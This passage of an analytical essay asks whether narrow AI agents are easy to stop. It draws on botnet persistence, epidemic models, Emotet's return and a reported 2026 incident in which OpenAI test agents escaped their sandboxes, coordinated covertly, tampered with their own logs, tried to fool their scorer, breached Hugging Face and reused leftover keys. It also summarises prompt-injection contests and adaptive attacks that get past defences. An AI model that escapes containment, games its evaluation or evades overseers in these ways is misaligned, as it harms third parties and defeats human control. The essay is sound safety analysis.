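Much of the network depends on a few bots. The researchers found 710 that appeared in other bots' lists more than 5,000 times, and nearly 97% of all bots had listed at least one of them. Of the 710, 83 stayed active throughout the measurements. A bot stays on a list for as long as it answers, so the longest-lived bots accumulate there without anyone planning it. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that defenders target these bots first. That might well break the network that carries orders, but it probably wouldn't stop the infections, because an infected device passes the file directly to the next one.

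### The arithmetic of reinfection

A simple model from epidemiology shows how malware can last this way. Let N be the number of vulnerable devices and I the number infected at a given moment. Then

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

The left side is the rate at which the number of infections changes over time, t. On the right, β is the number of devices that one infected device would infect per day if all the others were clean. As the malware spreads, more of its attempts reach devices that already have it, so the model multiplies β by 1 − I/N, the share still clean. γ is the rate at which infections end, for instance when somebody restarts the device. At γ = 0.4 per day, an average infection lasts two and a half days. A device that loses its infection can catch the malware again.

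A bot that scans addresses at random will find twice as many vulnerable devices if there are twice as many to find, so β is proportional to N.

Take 100,000 vulnerable devices, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 per day. The number of infections stops changing when β(1 − I/N) = γ, which gives

I = N(1 − γ/β) = 100,000 × (1 − 0.4/0.5) = 20,000

At that level, 8,000 infections end every day and 8,000 new ones begin. The botnet can last indefinitely even though no infection does.

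Now suppose that defenders clean 19,000 of the 20,000 infected devices (95%) in a single day, leaving 1,000. While infections are rare, they grow by about β − γ = 0.1, or 10%, a day. Growth slows as they approach 20,000 again. Solving the equation shows that the botnet reaches 10,000 devices, half its old size, after ln(19)/0.1, or about 29 days.

By contrast, the malware dies out if owners secure 30% of the devices so that they can't catch it again. N falls to 70,000 and β to 0.35, so infections end faster than new ones begin, even when almost every device is clean. But if there are 14,000 infections at the start, it takes more than 80 days for fewer than 100 to remain.

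The number of vulnerable devices determines where infections settle:

| Vulnerable devices (N) | β per day | Infections settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.55 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 20,000 |
| 90,000 | 0.45 | 10,000 |
| 70,000 | 0.35 | 0 |

Securing a tenth of the devices halves the number of infections, and securing slightly more than a fifth would end them. Likewise, adding vulnerable devices increases infections. In September 2025, the number of Mozi infections in Pakistan rose abruptly, and the count at one internet provider went from 4 addresses to 1,014. Attacks from the networks that grew most mainly targeted an old Netgear router. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody had connected a batch of outdated devices.

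The model is too simple to describe a real botnet closely, because it gives every device the same chance of infection and keeps both rates constant. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tried several epidemic models on six years of data about another botnet, Conficker, and decided against them. Constant rates are implausible over such a long period, and for some countries quite different values fitted the data equally well. The calculation still shows that reinfection alone can keep malware going, without repair or knowledge of who is removing it.

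### Conficker after six years

Conficker is a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, a third of all machines still lacked the patch.

Every day, Conficker's bots checked 250 new domain names for instructions, and its operators had to register only one of them to control the bots. Companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the whole list each day. By early 2009 this had largely cut the operators off. The group could also count the bots, because they kept contacting its servers for instructions.

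Asghari and colleagues analysed these records up to September 2014, when nearly a million machines were still infected, years after the operators had abandoned the botnet. After the peak, which most countries reached around the end of 2010, the median country's infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect. People who still had the worm were apparently less likely than average to upgrade or replace their computers.

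Several governments and industry groups had set up national clean-up centres, which told internet providers which customers had infected computers and offered those customers help and free removal tools. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how high it peaked or how fast it declined. Only a handful of countries had such centres, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Some providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. But two North American providers that did warn their customers reported that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

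General conditions in a country mattered much more. Technological development and the share of unlicensed software together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after adjusting for how many people used Windows XP and Vista. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, so old flaws stay unpatched and malware isn't removed automatically. This is only a correlation across countries, but it fits the model, in which the supply of vulnerable machines determines how much malware survives.

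Conficker did contain a little knowledge about its opponents. It disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and it blocked access to security websites. Its creators had anticipated what people would use against it and written the responses into the code, but the worm couldn't add new ones by itself.

Conficker's numbers fell year after year, which makes it a weaker counterexample to premise 3 than Mozi, but six years is still too long to count as "soon".

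### Survival without much effect

Neither botnet was achieving much by the time researchers counted the surviving bots. Conficker's bots were still requesting commands but receiving none. Conficker did most of its damage during the short period when its operators could still reach the bots. Two mistakes by the Working Group in March 2009 let the operators update some of them, and in April those bots began offering fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Nearly a million people bought it.

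Mozi accounted for 81% of the addresses that sent attacks to the Delft researchers but only 3% of the traffic. Its two most common sets of orders still tell the bots to report to an address that appears to be offline.

But leftover infections are not harmless. Mohammed and colleagues think that Mozi's creators could revive it. Machines that have had one infection for years are also vulnerable to others. In late 2014, about 15% of the internet addresses with signs of GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also showed signs of Conficker. The overlap was 6% when Asghari and colleagues compared the addresses day by day.

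These botnets became nearly idle because most of the damage they could do depended on someone giving them orders. If copies of an agent with its own harmful goal survived the way copies of Mozi do, each would keep doing harm for as long as it ran.

### Operators who rebuild

Many botnets are easier to disable than Mozi. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) examined 45 active botnets and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them just by taking over their domain names. To see how malware responds, the researchers ran samples while making the control servers seem unavailable. Some samples tried a few reserve addresses, kept generating new ones or contacted other bots directly, but others kept trying the addresses they had. The researchers tested this method on 595 samples whose behaviour they already knew, and 433 of these had no backup plan.

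This is good evidence for premise 3 as it applies to the programs, but not as it applies to their operators. Nadji and colleagues report that when defenders took over the domains of the Mariposa botnet, its operators bribed a domain registrar to give them back. In 2008, McColo, a hosting company that served several botnets, lost its connection to the internet. Spam fell by more than two-thirds, then returned to normal as the botnets moved to other companies. After a takedown of the Kelihos botnet in 2011, traffic to the targeted domains stopped the same day, but new variants of the malware soon appeared.

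*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations through a year in which the authorities acted against each operation or its partners. The study used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week.

| Malware | Action in late 2015 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dridex | Authorities redirected its domains for 60 days | It used more servers until about the end of February 2016, then fewer |
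| Dorkbot | Authorities and companies redirected its domains and seized servers | Activity dropped briefly, with no visible lasting effect |
| Upatre | Police arrested people behind Dyre, malware that Upatre installed | Activity fell sharply for weeks; from April 2016 it used different kinds of servers |

Ife and colleagues think the first row may show retaliation, but they stress that they can't tell from their data what caused any of these changes. The authorities may have redirected Dridex's control servers while the servers that distributed it were elsewhere. Dridex's operators may also have been preparing for trouble, since police had arrested one of them in August. Upatre's new servers appeared five months after the arrests, which is a long time for a reaction.

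An earlier study that Ife and colleagues cite gives better evidence on how long takedowns work. Edwards and colleagues (2015) modelled the amount of spam coming from different internet providers and found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. The effects lasted longest when the authorities seized equipment.

### The return of Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program that stole banking data. It later became a service through which other criminals could install their own malware on infected computers. It usually arrived by email in a Word or Excel document containing a macro, a small program that runs inside the document.

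In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of the Emotet botnet's several hundred servers and redirected the infected computers to servers of their own, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ukrainian police arrested two people who ran the network. The authorities then used Emotet's own update system to send the infected computers an update, which uninstalled the malware on 25 April.

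Emotet came back in November 2021. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot was still available because it had survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020, as Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues point out. Researchers quoted by The Record had not yet seen the new botnet send spam, but Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) describes malicious emails from it dated 15 November. In the first half of 2022, Boyarchuk and colleagues counted nine waves of Emotet attacks on customers of the software company VMware.

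The operators had also improved Emotet. WeLiveSecurity (2023), the blog of the security company ESET, lists new encryption, several new ways of disguising the code, and two modules that collected details about each infected computer. These details helped the operators tell real victims from researchers running Emotet to watch it.

In July 2022, Microsoft disabled macros in Office documents that came from the internet, having withdrawn an earlier attempt because users complained. Emotet infections dropped sharply, and its operators experimented with other kinds of file. In March 2023 they sent out Word documents with macros that no longer ran by default, and within about a week they had switched to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. None of this seems to have worked nearly as well as macros once had. The botnet went quiet at the beginning of April and was still quiet when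 ESET published its account that July. ESET thought the most likely reason was that the operators had found no good replacement for macros, although it could not rule out a break or a change of ownership.

The mass uninstall resembles the one-off clean-up in the reinfection model, and blocking macros resembles securing the devices. Emotet returned less than seven months after the uninstall. Microsoft announced the macro block early in 2022, so the operators had even longer to find a way round it, but they apparently failed. The comparison is loose, because Emotet's operators directed its spread through email, while the model assumes random scanning. Still, it suggests that defenders gain more from closing the route of infection than from deleting existing copies.

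Emotet's return does not count against premise 3, because it does not show an agent without world knowledge recovering on its own. If the agent is the program alone, people stopped it in 2021. It could not undo the uninstall, and it would have stayed gone if nobody had put it back. If the agent is the program together with its operators, it survived, but it was hardly narrow. The operators knew about police methods and American tax deadlines, and they had contacts in another gang who could help them start again.

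However, the second reading is usually the one that matters for stopping a harmful agent. A program that makes money for somebody probably has an operator, and how long it lasts then depends on how quickly that person can repair or replace it. A program without an operator can get the knowledge it lacks only if it can consult a general AI model.

A program can also continue under new operators. ESET mentions unconfirmed rumours that someone bought all or part of Emotet in January 2023. A later update made the program log its internal workings, which looked to ESET like an aid for someone who did not fully understand the code. A program may therefore survive its operator's arrest or retirement if someone else is willing to buy it.

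### How pathogens outlast drugs

Viruses and bacteria outlast drugs without knowledge or an operator. They copy themselves with occasional errors. Most errors make no difference or damage the copy, but a few happen to make a drug less effective. Without the drug, these variants have no advantage and stay rare. Once a patient takes it, the drug suppresses their competitors. The resistant variants then multiply until they make up nearly the whole population, though no individual virus has detected the drug or repaired itself.

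HIV can become resistant to a drug in two weeks. Wei and colleagues (1995), in *Viral dynamics in human immunodeficiency virus type 1 infection*, tracked the virus in the blood of patients who had started taking nevirapine, then an experimental drug. After 14 days, resistant variants had almost completely replaced the original virus. The virus in the blood and the cells producing it had a half-life of about two days, so the population renewed itself several times in that period.

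Doctors now treat HIV with several drugs at once. If one virus in 100,000 resists any given drug, and resistance to one drug doesn't make resistance to another more likely, then only one in 10<sup>15</sup> resists three drugs. A patient with ten billion viruses would have about 100,000 that resist any one drug and almost certainly none that resists all three. Defenders could likewise use several unrelated countermeasures against software at once instead of trying one after another.

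This process could protect a program only if its copies differed, they passed their differences on, and some of those differences helped against whatever people were doing to stop it. Ordinary malware mostly doesn't meet these conditions, because computers normally copy files exactly and a random change to a program's code will usually either break it or do nothing useful.

Malware authors deliberately create a kind of variation. Ife and colleagues found that Dorkbot replaced almost all its files from one week to the next. Such changes help malware avoid detection by making a file look new to antivirus software, while leaving its behaviour much the same. But if each new file is disguised afresh, the changes that worked well are not carried over to later files.

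Mozi comes slightly closer to evolving. Five versions of it are in circulation, and one became more common from about August 2025, rising sharply in the Pakistani networks where infections had jumped. This could be selection among existing versions, but it could equally be luck if this version happened to reach a new group of devices first. Mohammed and colleagues could not connect the rise to any particular cause. No sixth version appeared during the study, so there is no sign that Mozi produces useful variation of its own.

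A learned agent would be a more promising candidate. Small random changes to a neural network's weights often alter its behaviour slightly without breaking it, and researchers have trained networks by making such changes and keeping the copies that did best. If an agent's weights changed slightly each time it spread to a new machine, countermeasures would remove the copies they worked on, and the rest would keep spreading. After enough rounds, the population might get past a countermeasure that no single copy could represent, and premise 3 would fail even though no one had repaired the agent.

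Such an agent would need many copies and a fast turnover, as HIV has, and every copy would need a machine able to run it. Most of the malware files that Ife and colleagues measured were smaller than 326 kilobytes. A large neural network takes up thousands of times as much space and would not fit on the routers where Mozi persists.

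## Whether broader knowledge makes an agent harder to stop

According to the four-step argument, people can stop a narrow agent because they know many things it doesn't. If so, agents with more world knowledge should be harder to stop. There is now some evidence on this from outside games. In 2026, agents built on general language models broke into real computer systems during their developers' own tests.

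### What knowledge could add

Suppose the auction house suspends the camera bot's account. The bot can detect only that its bids no longer go through, which a bad connection could also cause. An agent built on a language model could read the suspension notice and recognise that somebody was trying to stop it. It might then do things nobody had trained it to do, such as opening an account on another site or paying a stranger to bid. It might also predict that staff would look for new accounts with the same bank card, and get a different card first.

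Resisting countermeasures takes actions as well as knowledge. An agent that knows what a power switch does still stops when someone presses it, unless it has been able to prepare. Knowledge can also make an agent easier to stop. A false notice that the auction has closed would have no effect on the camera bot, which can't read it, but it might fool an agent that can read.

### The attack on Hugging Face

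In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into part of the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The agents ran in sandboxes without their usual safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. They were not supposed to reach the internet or each other.

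The best account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. Because these AI agents were often unreliable, the counts below are approximate.

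Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board inside a service that the agents used to install software. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

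One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The system sometimes broke down into conflicts. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them, but they had still not found one by 13 July.

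Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But the paper on ExploitGym, which they had read, led them to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because its data might show how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. An agent that knew nothing about how researchers score tests could have submitted the flag and passed.

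On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The attack began the next day, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined it. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

### How long the agents lasted

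Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that software using a language model to sort through security alerts first flagged the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The size of the attack helped expose it. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, told a conference in Helsinki that the security team saw a great many attempts at once, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this was no ordinary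 human attacker.

OpenAI took longer. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and in late June they took control of the software service. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began fixing the flaws it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to leave messages and were using a different flaw to reach the internet.

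A new alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. By then, agents based on a different OpenAI model had found keys earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the service. So the access had outlasted the agents that first gained it, somewhat as a botnet can outlast any single infection. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the two investigations, stopped the test, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It had shut down nearly all copies of the models involved by 23 July, and it shut down the last known copy on 29 July.

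How long the agents persisted depends on where we start counting:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: OpenAI staff trace an alert to the test and let it run | 20 July: OpenAI contains the agents | 23 days |
| 5 July: OpenAI takes the software service offline | 20 July: OpenAI contains the agents | 15 days |
| 11 July: agents get into Hugging Face | 13 July: Hugging Face cuts them off | About 2.5 days |
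| 19 July: new alert at OpenAI | 20 July: OpenAI contains the agents | About a day |

The first row does not count as persistence because nobody was opposing the agents yet. The second row fits best, but for most of those 15 days OpenAI thought it had dealt with the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Once people understood the problem, they contained it in about a day. That supports premise 3, though the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. The dates also come mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how they look, and METR did not assess the company's response.

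A later incident suggests that people can respond faster, though still not immediately. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, though not every case was a successful attack. No court has tested these claims. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says it has added ways to halt dangerous tasks and a team that responds around the clock.

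### What the agents' knowledge did for them

The agents used world knowledge to infer that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. A program that could only exploit software flaws would not have made that inference. It is less clear whether this knowledge made the agents harder to stop.

The agents showed little sign of recognising people as opponents. At least a fifth of those METR examined showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it on a small scale. In every case METR saw, they reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not hiding from humans. An agent that set out to evade human defenders might do much better or much worse.

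The new message board of 8 July may not be a route that the agents found without training. OpenAI notes that they had been trained while the earlier board was in use, so they may have learned then to leave messages for each other. The repairs of 5 and 6 July, which the agents got round, were mostly meant for something other than the messages, because the people leading OpenAI's response did not yet know how much the messages mattered.

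Their one important prediction about people was the wrong guess about the scorer.

### People find weaknesses in general models too

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argued that an agent's average skill is a poor guide to its worst-case reliability. It cited KataGo and language models, which were far more general than KataGo but could still be exploited even after training against attacks. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It estimated a 35% chance that nobody would ever fix this vulnerability, but allowed that systems with both human-level skill and generality might be robust. The models it discussed are now several generations old, so newer tests are stronger evidence.

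Most of these tests use *indirect prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of doing what its user wants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer to the user. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

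Half a percent sounds safe, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At 0.5%, that takes 139 attempts, which a few people could make in an afternoon. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some scenarios are much harder than others. But successes in the contest kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas.

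The contest was easier for attackers than a real attack would be, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Newer models may do better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the organisers repeated the contest several times up to August 2026.

Developers can add defences to a model, but as with the repairs to KataGo, a fixed attack makes them look stronger than they are. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with an adaptive attack. A language model looks at the most successful injections so far, works out why others failed and writes a new one. It gets six rounds, and the only feedback it receives is how often each injection worked. These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, as the agent:

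| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Attack success depends heavily on the model. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fixed attack hardly ever worked with Claude Haiku 4.5, even without a defence. But Ma and colleagues note that stronger attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which used the model's weights and full knowledge of each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

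Some defences, including CaMeL and ROPE, did hold up. These two track where each piece of information came from, so that text written by a stranger cannot, for example, determine who receives a payment. They restrict what the agent can do, so they do not need to recognise an attack. CaMeL protected best overall, but with four of the five models it reduced the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks more than any other defence.

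Attacks worked best when the user had left the agent to decide what to do, for instance by telling it to carry out everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had spelled out the whole task. Much of a general agent's usefulness comes from such open-ended work. Unlike a Go program, which reads only the board, the rules and the moves, a general agent has to read whatever its work involves, so anyone who can write something it will read has a way to influence it.

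This does not mean that general agents are as easy to beat as KataGo, because a contest participant's attempt is hardly comparable to a game against an adversary trained to beat one particular system. A successful injection also makes an agent take a wrong action without stopping it. To stop a harmful agent, people would have to plant something that made it quit, such as a convincing message that its task was complete. Neither Dziemian and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested that.

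### Malware that consults a language model

Some malware now falls between narrow and general agents. In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described programs that query a language model while they run. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google judged that it was still in development and could not yet break into anything. A hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence was already using another, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It got its commands by prompting a model hosted on Hugging Face, instead of carrying a fixed list.

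A program like this is small enough to spread like ordinary malware and can draw on far more knowledge than its own files could hold. But it depends on an outside service, as a bot depends on its control server. The company that runs the model can cancel the account, refuse the requests or pass what it sees to the police. When Google found PROMPTFLUX, it disabled the accounts and other resources involved. An operator can open or steal another account, but the malware cannot do so itself unless someone has built in that ability.

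Refusals by commercial models hinder defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with these models, they blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying malicious commands from someone planning to use them. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Malware operators can do the same to avoid depending on an AI company, but they then need powerful computers, which defenders can find and shut down like any other server.

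### Why these cases do not isolate knowledge

Comparing the Hugging Face agents with a Mirai bot or a Go program tells us very little about whether broader knowledge makes an agent harder to stop, because the agents differ from both in many other ways. There were hundreds of them, they had OpenAI's computing power, they could run programs and install software, and their task was to break into things. Seven hundred narrow agents with the same tools and a shared message board might also have been hard to stop.

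The attack allows a rough comparison between two OpenAI models that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of comparable size. OpenAI says that the research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, was responsible for most of the activity. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, but its attempts to go further failed. If the two models had about the same knowledge, then persistence and teamwork made the difference. That assumption is uncertain, because models of similar size can differ in what they know. There may also have been fewer GPT-5.6 agents on the board.

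How the test was scored may matter more than either. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve its task failed whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for the attack. This scoring would explain why the agents kept going when they could have given up, regardless of how much they knew.

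METR's inquiry could not settle this because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible, which could take weeks or months.

### A comparison that would

A proper test would give two agents the same actions and the same opponents, and vary only how much they know. For the camera bot, for example, researchers could set up a simulated auction site with its own email and bank, and build two bidding bots that can take the same actions, including sending messages and opening accounts. One bot would be trained only on auction records, and the other on general text as well. Both would receive the same inputs, including suspension notices, so that the test doesn't also vary their access to information. Each would run as a single copy with the same computing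 budget.

Teams of defenders would then try to stop each bot without knowing which one they were facing. Half the teams would meet the narrow bot first and half the broad one, because people get better with practice. Let T be the time from a team's first countermeasure until the bot stops, and L the length of a trial. The effect of broader knowledge on persistence is

Δ = E[min(T, L) | broad] − E[min(T, L) | narrow]

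where E is the average over all teams. The formula uses min(T, L) because some bots may still be running when the trial ends. If the broad bot lasts five hours on average in six-hour trials and the narrow one lasts two, Δ is three hours.

The hard part is building the bots. They should be equally good at buying cameras when nobody interferes, or the result may only reflect a difference in skill. But a network that also learns about the world will probably need more training to reach the same skill, so the researchers can't match both skill and training. They could instead start with one general model and remove its knowledge of everything except auctions. Removal methods tend to leave some of that knowledge in place, so the narrow bot would know more than it should and Δ would probably come out too small. Similar results from both approaches would be fairly convincing.

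The same set-up could show which kind of knowledge matters. Researchers could give the narrow bot a simple signal that switches on when somebody is trying to stop it, and train the bot on what the signal means. If it then lasted as long as the broad bot, the broad bot's advantage would have come from recognising opposition. If it didn't, they could teach it about other auction sites, and then about what the staff usually do next.

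A Δ close to zero would be evidence against the idea that narrow agents are easy to stop because they lack broad knowledge. It would suggest that people can stop them mainly because people control the accounts and the power supply. Δ could also be negative, since defenders can try to persuade the broad agent to stop.

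## Harm done before the agent is stopped

If a bidding bot lasts five hours instead of two, other bidders may miss out on a few more cameras. But an agent at a chemical plant may kill people in its first three minutes. So premise 4, that people can recover from the harm a narrow agent does before they stop it, may be false even if they always stop it eventually.

### Who has to recover

Harm is *recoverable* if people can undo it by stopping the agent and repairing the damage. For example, a bank can reverse a payment, and a company can restore deleted files from a backup. Harm is *unrecoverable* if it remains after people have stopped the agent and repaired what they can, such as a death or the destruction of the only copy of a record.

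An event can be unrecoverable for the people it hits even if everyone else can recover. If a bot bankrupts a camera shop, the owner may never open another, but the town can still buy cameras. Even a disaster that kills thousands usually leaves a society that can rebuild. Very few harms are unrecoverable for humanity as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the danger of such harms *existential risk*. Turchin and Denkenberger note in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that the term covers drastic damage to humanity's future potential as well as extinction.

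A single death refutes premise 4 if the premise is about each person an agent harms, but if it is about humanity, an agent could do as much damage as a world war without refuting it. Someone deciding whether to permit narrow agents needs a standard between these two, such as whether a city or an industry could recover, and how many people would die.

### How harm adds up

People respond to a harmful agent in four steps. They notice that something is wrong (detection), work out the cause (diagnosis), stop the agent (action) and undo the damage (repair). This section includes harm done before detection, although the time before detection is not part of the agent's persistence.

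Let h(t) be the rate at which the agent does harm *t* hours after it starts, for example in dollars per hour, and let S(t) be the probability that it is still running then. The expected harm is

H = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> h(t) · S(t) dt

In the simplest case, the agent does harm at a constant rate h, and people have the same chance of stopping it in every hour, however long it has already run. If that chance is λ per hour, then S(t) = e<sup>−λt</sup> and

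H = h/λ

The mean time until people stop the agent is 1/λ. If that is 72 hours, an agent that steals $1,000 an hour will steal $72,000 on average.

Some agents do their harm all at once, after a period of preparation. Suppose an agent needs 24 uninterrupted hours to find and erase every backup a company has. If the mean survival time is 72 hours, the chance that the agent is still running after 24 hours is e<sup>−24/72</sup>, or about 0.72. An irreversible act that needs 30 days succeeds with probability e<sup>−720/72</sup>, or about 0.00005. If a thousand agents attempt the 30-day act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.04.

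A response that takes three days on average does little against the 24-hour act but is very effective against the 30-day one. To make the 24-hour act fail nine times out of ten, people would have to cut the average response time from 72 hours to about ten.

The assumption of a constant λ is unrealistic, however. Before discovery, λ is close to zero, because people rarely stop something they don't know about. Suppose instead that detection, diagnosis and action take 24 hours each on average, one after the other, and that each has a constant chance of finishing in any hour. The mean is still 72 hours, and so the expected theft is still $72,000. But the probability that the agent is still running after *t* hours becomes

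S(t) = e<sup>−x</sup>(1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/24

This changes the odds for irreversible acts:

| Time the act needs | Chance of success, constant λ | Chance of success, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 72 hours | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 7 days | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 30 days | 0.00005 | 0.00000000005 |

People almost never complete all three stages on the first day, which helps an agent that needs only a day. An agent that needs 30 days has a tiny chance of success if people notice it within a day or so, but malware often goes unnoticed for much longer. If nobody notices the agent for six weeks, it will succeed.

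Late detection also makes a quick reaction less valuable. If the thief runs for 30 days before anyone notices it and for another 72 hours afterwards, it steals $792,000. Stopping it as soon as someone noticed it would have saved only $72,000.

The figure of 0.04 for a thousand agents assumes that they succeed or fail independently, which copies of the same program rarely do. Someone who works out how to stop one copy can often stop them all, and then a thousand copies have little more chance than one. The same lapse by defenders can also protect every copy. If there is a 1% chance that defenders have no way to notice any of the copies for a month, then the 30-day act has at least a 1% chance of success. That minimum is about 200 times the simple model's figure for a single agent, and it is the same for one copy as for a thousand.

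### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for a different purpose, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server the switch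 still started Power Peg, and the counter no longer stopped it.

When 212 small orders set off the fault, Knight's router turned them into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

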